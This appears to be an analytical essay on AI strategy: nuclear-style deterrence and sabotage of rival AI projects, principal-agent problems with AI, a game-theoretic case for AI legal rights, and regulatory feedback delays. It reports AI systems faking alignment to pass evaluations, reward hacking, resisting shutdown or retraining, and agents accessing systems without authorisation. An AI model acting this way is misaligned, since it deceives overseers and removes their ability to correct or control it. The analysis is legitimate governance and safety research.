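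Suppose a state would gain 10 from a first strike that went unanswered and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. If the victim's weapons have a 90% chance of surviving and its leaders have a 50% chance of using them, retaliation is 45% likely, and the attacker's expected loss is about 445. Even a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) can therefore deter an attack even when there is a lot of doubt about whether leaders would carry out the threat.

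Weapons that can survive an attack also remove a reason to launch quickly. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the decision to use nuclear weapons as a stag hunt, in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. A country whose missiles are safe on submarines has less reason to attack out of fear, because it can wait to find out whether an alarm is false.

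MAD deterred the use of nuclear weapons but not their development. The two superpowers built tens of thousands of them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI disables the rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. The reasoning has four steps:

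1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals would not trust a promise to use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI.
3. Rivals would therefore spy on the project and prepare to disable it. They could do so because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
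4. A state that expected its rivals to disable its project would have little reason to start it.

In the intended equilibrium, no state tries to gain dominance because each expects the others would stop it, and no state sabotages a rival that is holding back, so the threat of sabotage is never carried out.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no people directing the research. Rival states would respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and with physical attacks on data centres only as a last resort. To keep the standoff stable, states would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and allow some form of inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement that is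 easier to verify.

### Punishing an attack and preventing an invention

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to pre-empt a project. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if the victim doesn't know who did it.

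The reply is fair, but if MAIM works differently from MAD, the decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would succeed.

The difference also affects how strong the threat has to be. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 and a failed one leaves a state 10 worse off than if it had never tried. A state that cares only about the expected payoff will make the bid unless sabotage is more than 91% likely to stop it. In the nuclear example, a probability of retaliation of about 1% was enough, because the punishment was a hundred times larger than the prize. If the rival could raise the loss from failure to 100, the threshold for sabotage would fall to 50%, but the rival would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of the project. A state that feared losing control of its own AI would value success less, so a weaker threat would deter it.

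Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a similar objection. A state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose if it went ahead and its rival sabotaged the programme. In the calculation, the extra loss from failure is therefore close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time and information, but in making it Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the threat might not deter.

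Under MAIM, restraint is an equilibrium if sabotage is reliable enough and states sabotage only real bids for superintelligence, though both conditions are hard to meet. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, therefore goes too far in claiming that MAIM has no equilibrium.

MAIM also has no equivalent of the missile submarine, which lets a nuclear power absorb an attack and respond later. A state that waited until its rival had superintelligence might no longer be able to respond, so it has to act on incomplete evidence. Secure nuclear forces were supposed to spare leaders from having to do that.

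The use of force against nuclear programmes is a closer precedent than MAD, but its record is less reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on nuclear weapons. Iraq and Iran were also weaker than the states that acted against them, and could not attack those states' programmes in return. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

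### Root's sabotage game

MAIM requires a state to believe that its rival will leave it alone if it shows restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, gives a reason to doubt this. It models the United States and China, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

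The following payoffs are invented to illustrate this type of game and are not Root's. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B leaves A's project alone | B sabotages A's project |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B's project alone** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A sabotages B's project** | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (12 instead of 10) or sabotages (5 instead of 2). A country therefore can't credibly promise to sabotage only if its rival makes a bid for dominance, because it gains by sabotaging anyway. Since the rival will be sabotaged even if it shows restraint, the threat gives it no reason to hold back. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage keeps the peace as long as nobody has to carry it out, whereas in this game both countries sabotage all the time.

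Root then adds three complications that each make the competition fiercer and less stable. First, "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI would increase the reward for getting ahead. Second, repeated play helps cooperation only while the victim can still punish cheating, and successful sabotage or a wonder weapon might make that impossible. Third, the option of a pre-emptive strike gives each side a reason to fear waiting.

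In his last extension, by contrast, accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on non-proliferation. In the invented example, a country gains 2 by sabotaging a cooperative rival. Suppose each country also loses 0.5 from hostile competition in the first round, 1 in the second and so on. By the fifth round each loses 2.5, which outweighs the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival, and the game has become a stag hunt. Cooperation would still require each side to trust the other, and several rounds of sabotage would make that harder.

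### Can a rival see the bid in time?

A threat to stop a project can't deter anyone if rivals can't detect the project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit, and that sudden jumps in ability could surprise even a state that is watching. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their reply shows that MAIM did not create the danger, but not that MAIM would work despite it.

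A state can miss a rival's bid for dominance or mistake an ordinary AI project for one. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and a spy agency detects 90% of real bids but also raises the alarm over 10% of ordinary projects. Only about 32% of its alarms would be about real bids. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary projects, and rivals that had done nothing wrong would learn that restraint did not protect them.

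A clear line between acceptable and unacceptable projects would make deterrence easier, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at the intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research without human direction. But companies are automating their research gradually, and no visible event would mark the moment when people stopped directing it. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for other states to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months to years in most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier line if inspections made it enforceable.

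They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by taking down the power grid. The example supports some vagueness about the size of an attack, but it is less helpful for AI research, where a rival could cross the line without visibly harming anyone, and perhaps without realising that others saw it as a line.

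*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a sabotage regime largely depends on AI projects being secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for rival states to spy on them and disrupt them. Companies that improve their security after a theft or an escape, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, may also keep rival states out, without intending to affect the balance between states.

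### If an attack only delays the project

MAIM also works only if an attack has a lasting effect. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international moratorium. His proposal assumed that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and that stopping it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM depends on the same assumptions, but without a treaty to make detection easier.

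Suppose a project is six months from superintelligence when an attack destroys six months of progress. If the attacker can do this every six months, the project never finishes. If each attack takes ten months to prepare, the project finishes 18 months after the first attack. The victim also learns from each attack what to protect, so later attacks are likely to be harder.

How easily a project can be sabotaged also depends on how much computing power it needs. A training run that needs a huge data centre is a fairly easy target. Sabotage is harder if the developer can spread the work over many sites, which a saboteur would have to find and hit, or can reach a dangerous level of ability with fewer chips. Copies of the model weights stored elsewhere would survive the loss of any one site, as would the researchers' knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in the near term, protecting a project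 against all these attacks would take so much time and effort that it would fall behind. That is plausible for a company in a close commercial race, but less so for a government willing to pay for secrecy.

Protecting AI projects better could even make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence over racing because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But it warns that deterrence would become unstable if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles.

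### Does the threat cause the war it is meant to prevent?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state that relied on MAIM would eventually have to choose between backing down and risking nuclear war to stop an AI project that might have failed anyway.

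Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one that upsets the balance. They add that states would be tempted to attack in any case. Russia, for example, might prefer open war if it had no hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, agreed warnings and a graded response would make an existing danger more manageable.

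If great powers are going to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, agreed limits on sabotage are an improvement. But if many states would otherwise have hesitated, a public doctrine that treats data centres as legitimate targets could make attacks more common. No two great powers have openly attacked each other's AI projects, so there is no precedent to judge from.

Deterrence could protect AI projects instead of threatening them. One of the works in Hatz's review suggests that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A state that adopted this policy would make MAIM riskier for everyone else.

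Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, borrow a different Cold War idea, the ability to survive an attack. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however AI develops. This conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not harden their projects so much that rivals see it as an escalation. Resilience could reduce the pressure to attack early if it meant that a rival's breakthrough would no longer be decisive. But it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control.

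### The US–China dialogue

Communication between rivals helped nuclear deterrence, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China have begun something similar for AI. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

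In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border incident of this kind, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

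A working channel would help with one of MAIM's problems, which is that a runaway agent that breaks into foreign systems can look like deliberate sabotage. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if the other side believed it. But a state that reports an incident also reveals a weakness in its systems, possibly to a rival that plans to exploit it. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

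The planned topics for the US-China AI dialogue do not include a limit on building superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments can oppose these without giving up anything in their competition with each other. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

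In November, Bessent said the dialogue would probably also include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue" and that the warning channel was still being set up. He did not announce an agreed threshold for incidents or any results from a meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement may already go about as far as relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

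## What changes when the AI system is itself a player?

Race and deterrence models treat advanced AI as a prize or a weapon that its owner controls. These models can include disasters, but they treat them as accidents whose likelihood depends on how careful the developers are. If an AI system can pursue aims of its own, the risk also depends on what the system chooses to do, which in turn depends on how it expects people to treat it. A country could win the race, only for its AI to use the new power for its own aims. A threat to bomb data centres might deter the government that owns them but give the AI running there a reason to copy itself elsewhere.

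None of this requires the AI to be conscious. Saying that an AI wants an outcome means only that it tends to choose actions that bring that outcome about.

### Delegating to an agent with other aims

Economists usually analyse delegation with the principal-agent model. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent, such as an employee, who knows more about the work and may have different goals. Economists call the problem adverse selection when the agent has private information before the deal is made, such as what the work will cost, and moral hazard when the principal cannot see what the agent does afterwards.

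Suppose a shop has a 90% chance of earning 100 if its manager works hard and a 50% chance otherwise, and the manager needs an extra 10 in pay to make hard work worthwhile. An owner who could see the effort would pay 10 for it and expect to keep 80. If she sees only the results, she has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 25. She would then pay 22.5 on average and keep 67.5. That is more than the 50 she could expect if the manager didn't work hard, but 12.5 less than if she could see the effort.

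She could instead pay a fixed wage, inspect at random and dismiss a manager she catches slacking. If the job is worth 50 more to the manager than the next best option, and slacking saves 10, this deters slacking as long as the chance of getting caught is at least 20%.

### Do the same remedies work on an AI?

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Unlike a manager who receives a bonus, the model gets nothing it can keep or spend, and a developer normally stops giving rewards once customers are using the finished model. Rewarding a model is closer to shaping an employee's habits than to paying a wage. This gives developers a power that employers lack, but they can reward only what they measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield,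 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle through the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

Developers also face a version of adverse selection when models score well. One model may score well because it has acquired the intended aim, and another because it behaves well whenever doing so helps it pass. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which kind of model it has.

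Monitoring is in some ways easier with an AI than with a person. A developer can log every output, run the same model on the same task thousands of times, and copy all its weights, although nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from them. But random inspections work only if the agent can't predict them. A manager who knew the inspection days could slack on all the others, and evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, may give a model the same advantage.

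Dismissal is the weakest of the three remedies. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that a developer has good reason to replace even a partly misaligned model. The developer will switch from a model whose goals overlap with its own by 40% to one whose goals overlap by 80%. The threat of dismissal deters a model only to the extent that good behaviour improves its prospects. Suppose staying in use is worth 50 to a model and it could gain 10 by misbehaving. If good behaviour guaranteed its survival, the certainty of being replaced for misbehaving would deter it. If the developer is 95% likely to replace it anyway, it loses only 2.5 in expectation by misbehaving, which is less than the 10 it gains.

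The threat of replacement can deter an AI system only if the system cares whether it continues. But a system that cares about this also has a reason to hide its faults or resist being switched off.

### Misaligned AI as an incomplete contract

The boat race illustrates a problem lawyers and economists know well. A complete contract would set out what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and would align agent and principal perfectly, but people can hardly ever write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas.

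They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Just as parties leave some matters out of a contract because no court could verify them, designers leave out some things people value because no known technique can turn them into a reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that developers should plan for them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

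The pea contract works anyway because law and custom fill the gaps, so both parties understand that rotten peas don't count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions in the same way. A human security tester told to break into a practice system would know not to attack other companies' servers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test in July 2026.

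However, understanding the custom may not be enough. A supplier of rotten peas also fears a lawsuit, but a court cannot collect damages from an AI that owns nothing.

Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more. Developers do something similar when they revise a model's rewards between versions. But a capable system that expected such a revision might withhold information to keep its current reward. Economists' explanations of strategic gaps in contracts mostly don't apply to AI, because machines don't bargain over their rewards, but a system that withheld information for this reason would be acting strategically.

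### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model what happens when an AI is at least partly misaligned, can anticipate what people will do, and has roughly human-level power. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could win whatever people did. Between these extremes, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it. An attack by the AI is anything it does that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, since a survivor could strike back.

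The payoffs are illustrative, with the humans' listed first:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In setting the payoffs, Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking is better than being struck. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

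By this definition, a company "attacks" whenever it retires an old model, which is ordinary business. The company benefits, but any retaliation could harm everyone.

Several obvious solutions fail in the model. Threatening an AI with legal penalties adds no deterrence if it already expects people to destroy it. A contract not to attack is worthless because no court would survive a breach to enforce it.

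A legal right not to be deleted works better, but it is fragile. Suppose people make an obedient AI work for them, and the law requires them to leave it an amount *t* out of the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The AI prefers obeying to fighting if *t* is above 1,000. People prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone if they keep more than 3,000, so any *t* between 1,000 and 2,000 works. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999, so no amount would work. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever the AI keeps comes out of their share.

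### Turning conflict into trade

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongful harm, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce such a deal because it is small, and both sides would gain from it. The AI would need property rights to keep its earnings, and protection from deliberate destruction because any offer made to it would otherwise resemble a threat.

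In their example, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 available from a successful attack, and the game is then a stag hunt.

That calculation ignores discounting, the lower value people usually place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade adds up to 3,000, short of the 5,000 needed to match attack. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one deal a day, but only about 0.7% a year with one deal a month. Larger gains from each deal would allow a higher discount.

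Peaceful trade also requires trust, though less of it when the gains are larger. Each side must be 99.9% confident that the other will not attack if trade is worth 5,001 in total, but only 17% confident if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still exploit the AI instead, because giving up that option is better evidence of good faith than a promise.

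The argument also depends on people having something to sell. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. If a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour spends half an hour on her own taxes, she gives up $500 of work, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers and save the chips for tasks it values more. But if energy were the scarce resource, people would be competing with the AI for what they need to live, and the AI would do better to take their share.

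The evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging but hard to apply to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein cite less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a side that could copy itself or do without the other's labour, as an AI system might.

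### When the two sides already need each other

In a later extension of the model, posted online, people and the AI already depend on each other when the game begins. For example, if an AI needed people to maintain its data centres, and people relied on the AI to run power grids, a successful attack might be worth only 2,500 to either side. Ignoring each other would still be worth 3,000, so the game would be a stag hunt even without new rights.

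This peace might not last. If robots took over the maintenance, an attack could again be worth 5,000 to the AI. The AI would then prefer to attack no matter what people did. People would still prefer peace if they could count on it, but they would expect an attack and strike first. Similarly, in the extension, a single developer and its AI can cooperate early on, but cooperation gets harder as the AI becomes self-sufficient.

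### Power, copies and changing payoffs

Rights could help an AI become strong enough not to need peace. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the incentives with a war that both sides are equally likely to win and that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95% and the war destroyed only 5%, the AI could expect about 90% from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but people would get less than 10%.

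The proposed answer is to attach duties to the rights. The AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight, and it would have to keep records of its use of computing power. Enforcing these duties would require reliable monitoring, which developers don't yet have. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights is still worth the risk, because in their model conflict is practically certain without rights. But if mutual dependence already made peace possible, rights might do harm by helping the AI become independent sooner.

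Copying could also make contracts with AIs hard to enforce. A court can fine a company because the company has a registered identity and its own assets. But if a thousand copies of an AI model share the same aims, seizing the property of the one that broke a contract may hardly affect the others. It is also unclear whether a contract still binds an AI model after retraining has changed its goals. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, which is reasonable if copies coordinate closely, as many of OpenAI's agents did in July. But they concede that unrestricted copying could destroy the incentives for peace, and they would deny AIs a right to reproduce.

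Payoffs may also change faster than trust can develop. Suppose a model makes one deal a day and has a 1 in 180 chance each day of being replaced, so it lasts about six months on average. Its future trade is worth about 540, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Protecting the model from destruction would give it longer to trade, but would also limit its developer's freedom to replace a model the developer no longer trusted.

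### Do language models act like players?

A player in game theory has consistent preferences and takes other players' likely choices into account. Some AI systems clearly anticipate other players' choices. Salib and Goldstein cite CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. In 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average, and it sometimes broke alliances it had made. But CICERO combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves, so its success is weak evidence of how a language model behaves alone.

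In one reported experiment, Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. This is evidence that a model can conceal an aim it has been given, but not that ordinary training produces such an aim.

Evidence from games played for points, such as the race experiment that compared people with language models, is harder to interpret. The points were of no use to the models, and their training data includes a great deal of writing about famous games. A better test would keep the story but change the payoffs so that cooperation became the better choice. A model that still defected would probably be repeating what it had learned from writing about the prisoner's dilemma.

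## Can regulators steer a technology that grows faster than they respond?

Governments will misjudge AI systems and have to correct their mistakes later. Control engineers face a similar problem whenever corrections take time. People who complain that AI moves faster than the law are borrowing an idea from control theory, usually without the mathematics. The idea is that a correction can fail because it comes too late, no matter how strong it is.

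### The parts of a feedback loop

| Part | In a heated room | In AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Target: the desired state | 20°C | A rule, such as a ban on releasing models that help to make weapons |
| Sensor: measures the actual state | Thermometer | Tests, audits and incident reports |
| Controller: compares the two and decides what to do | Thermostat | A regulator |
| Actuator: changes the system | Boiler | Fines, or orders to change or withdraw a model |

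When a room is too cold, the thermostat turns on the boiler, and the thermometer registers the rise in temperature. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the deviation. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

A feedback loop cannot correct anything if one of its parts is missing. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for auditors, who act as sensors, but not for penalties, which would act as the actuator.

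*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists the strengths and weaknesses of feedback. Feedback can stabilise an unstable system and make a good system from bad components, which is encouraging for regulators with limited staff and imperfect tests. But it can also cause instability, and it feeds measurement errors into the system, so a regulator who reacts strongly to every false alarm will disrupt harmless work.

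### How a late correction makes a system swing

Suppose a country has 100 more AI security incidents a month than its regulator will tolerate. Each month, the regulator tightens or loosens the rules just enough to cancel the excess in the latest figures. If the figures are current, the excess disappears after one month.

If the figures are a month old, the regulator keeps tightening after the problem has gone. The excess runs 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, then repeats forever. A negative number means the rules are stricter than the regulator intended and are probably blocking useful work. If the figures are two months old, the swings grow. The excess falls to −200 by the fifth month and reaches 400 by the tenth.

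The regulator could reduce these swings by correcting only part of the excess each month. That works if the problem stays the same size while the regulator waits, but not if it grows quickly.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip is a familiar example of a problem that grows, because a small lean soon becomes a large one. According to modelling studies cited in *Balancing with Vibration*, a person can balance the stick only if their reaction delay is below a critical value, and even then they may fail. Long sticks are easier because they fall more slowly. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for the human delay. That is long enough to make feedback control unstable, yet skilled people keep the stick upright, so a better controller may cope with a delay that a simple one cannot.

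### The longest delay a simple controller can tolerate

In the simplest model of a growing problem, a deviation *y* grows at rate *a*, and a controller pushes it back with strength *k* after a delay *T*:

*dy/dt* = *a* · *y*(*t*) − *k* · *y*(*t* − *T*)

Without a delay, any *k* larger than *a* makes the deviation shrink. With a delay, the push depends on how large the deviation was *T* months ago. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) uses an earlier theorem to show that no value of *k* works once *T* reaches 1/*a*.

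The reason is visible at the boundary between stability and instability, where the deviation swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. There, the equation gives *T* = arctan(ω/*a*)/ω, where ω is the speed of the swing. The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number, so *T* must be less than 1/*a*. A stronger push makes the swings faster and the tolerable delay shorter.

A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows at a rate of 0.693/*D*, so the limit 1/*a* is about 1.44 doubling times. With a delay that long, the deviation grows to 2.7 times its original size before the first correction takes effect. The table gives the longest tolerable delay for two values of *D*.

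| Strength of the push | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above the growth rate | just under 5.8 months | just under 10.1 months |
| 1.5 times the growth rate | 4.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 5 times | 1.6 months | 2.8 months |

Applying this to AI is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that AI harms follow the equation. Suppose the harm from some kind of AI misuse doubles every four months. A regulator that takes three months to notice a change, two to decide and one to act has a delay of six months, so it cannot stabilise the harm with any penalty based on what it last observed. If it noticed after one month, the delay would be four months, and it could stabilise the harm with a penalty between 1 and about 1.67 times the growth rate. With a weaker penalty the harm would keep growing, and a stronger one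 would cause growing swings.

### How fast AI capability is growing

The two doubling times in the table come from METR's measurements of a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days, or six to seven months, since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's stricter horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. By the formula, the limit on delay would be about 4.2 months for the 89-day doubling time and 6.1 months for the institute's.

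These measurements are uncertain. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the 89-day pace. The tests are also nearly too easy for the best models. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that. The tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, which is a small part of what people do with AI.

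Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The same models can show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in task length. Applying the delay limit requires an exponential growth rate for the thing the regulator wants to control, which neither measure provides.

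### How long governments take

The European Union's AI law is a clear example of a slow response. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to apply that month. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

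The first of those dates is 40 months after the law entered into force. Over that period, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold if they doubled every four months, or about fiftyfold if they doubled every seven months.

Applying existing rules is usually faster than writing new ones, but officials first have to know that something has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. In the four-month illustration, that gap of roughly three months would use up about half of the maximum delay before anyone in government had begun to decide what to do.

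Companies, too, can be slow to notice problems in their own systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a two-month lag at OpenAI, drawing on a report by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

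Governments can also act quickly. In June, the American government restricted two Anthropic models within days of their launch. Regulation involves two feedback loops: a regulator applies the powers it already has, which can take days or months, and a legislature changes those powers, which often takes years. On the figures above, the legislative loop is far too slow to respond to each new generation of models. It may not need to if the law gives the regulator broad enough powers, reliable information and a sufficient range of responses in advance.

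### What the delay limit leaves out

The equation describes deviation from a target, which is not the same as AI capability. A model that can work twice as long without help does not necessarily do twice as much harm. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards it has and how well the people it could be used against protect themselves. Harm could stay flat for years while capability grows, then jump when a model first becomes able to do something dangerous.

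The push in the equation also changes smoothly, whereas a regulator may do nothing for months and then order a company to stop. A halt can end the growth, which no push in the equation does. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 worked this way.

Another way round the limit is to act on a forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues calculate what state the system will be in when the correction arrives and base the correction on that. This can stabilise systems that ordinary delayed feedback cannot, but it requires a good model of the system. In the equation, an error in the starting estimate grows at the same rate as the deviation. If the deviation doubles every four months, the error grows eightfold in a forecast for a year ahead.

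Governments can also set a rule before they need it. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a percentage fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide what to do during a crash. A law could require stronger security as soon as a model passes a specified test. Regulators would then have to wait only for the test, not for a decision. Review before release goes further because the check comes before the harm.

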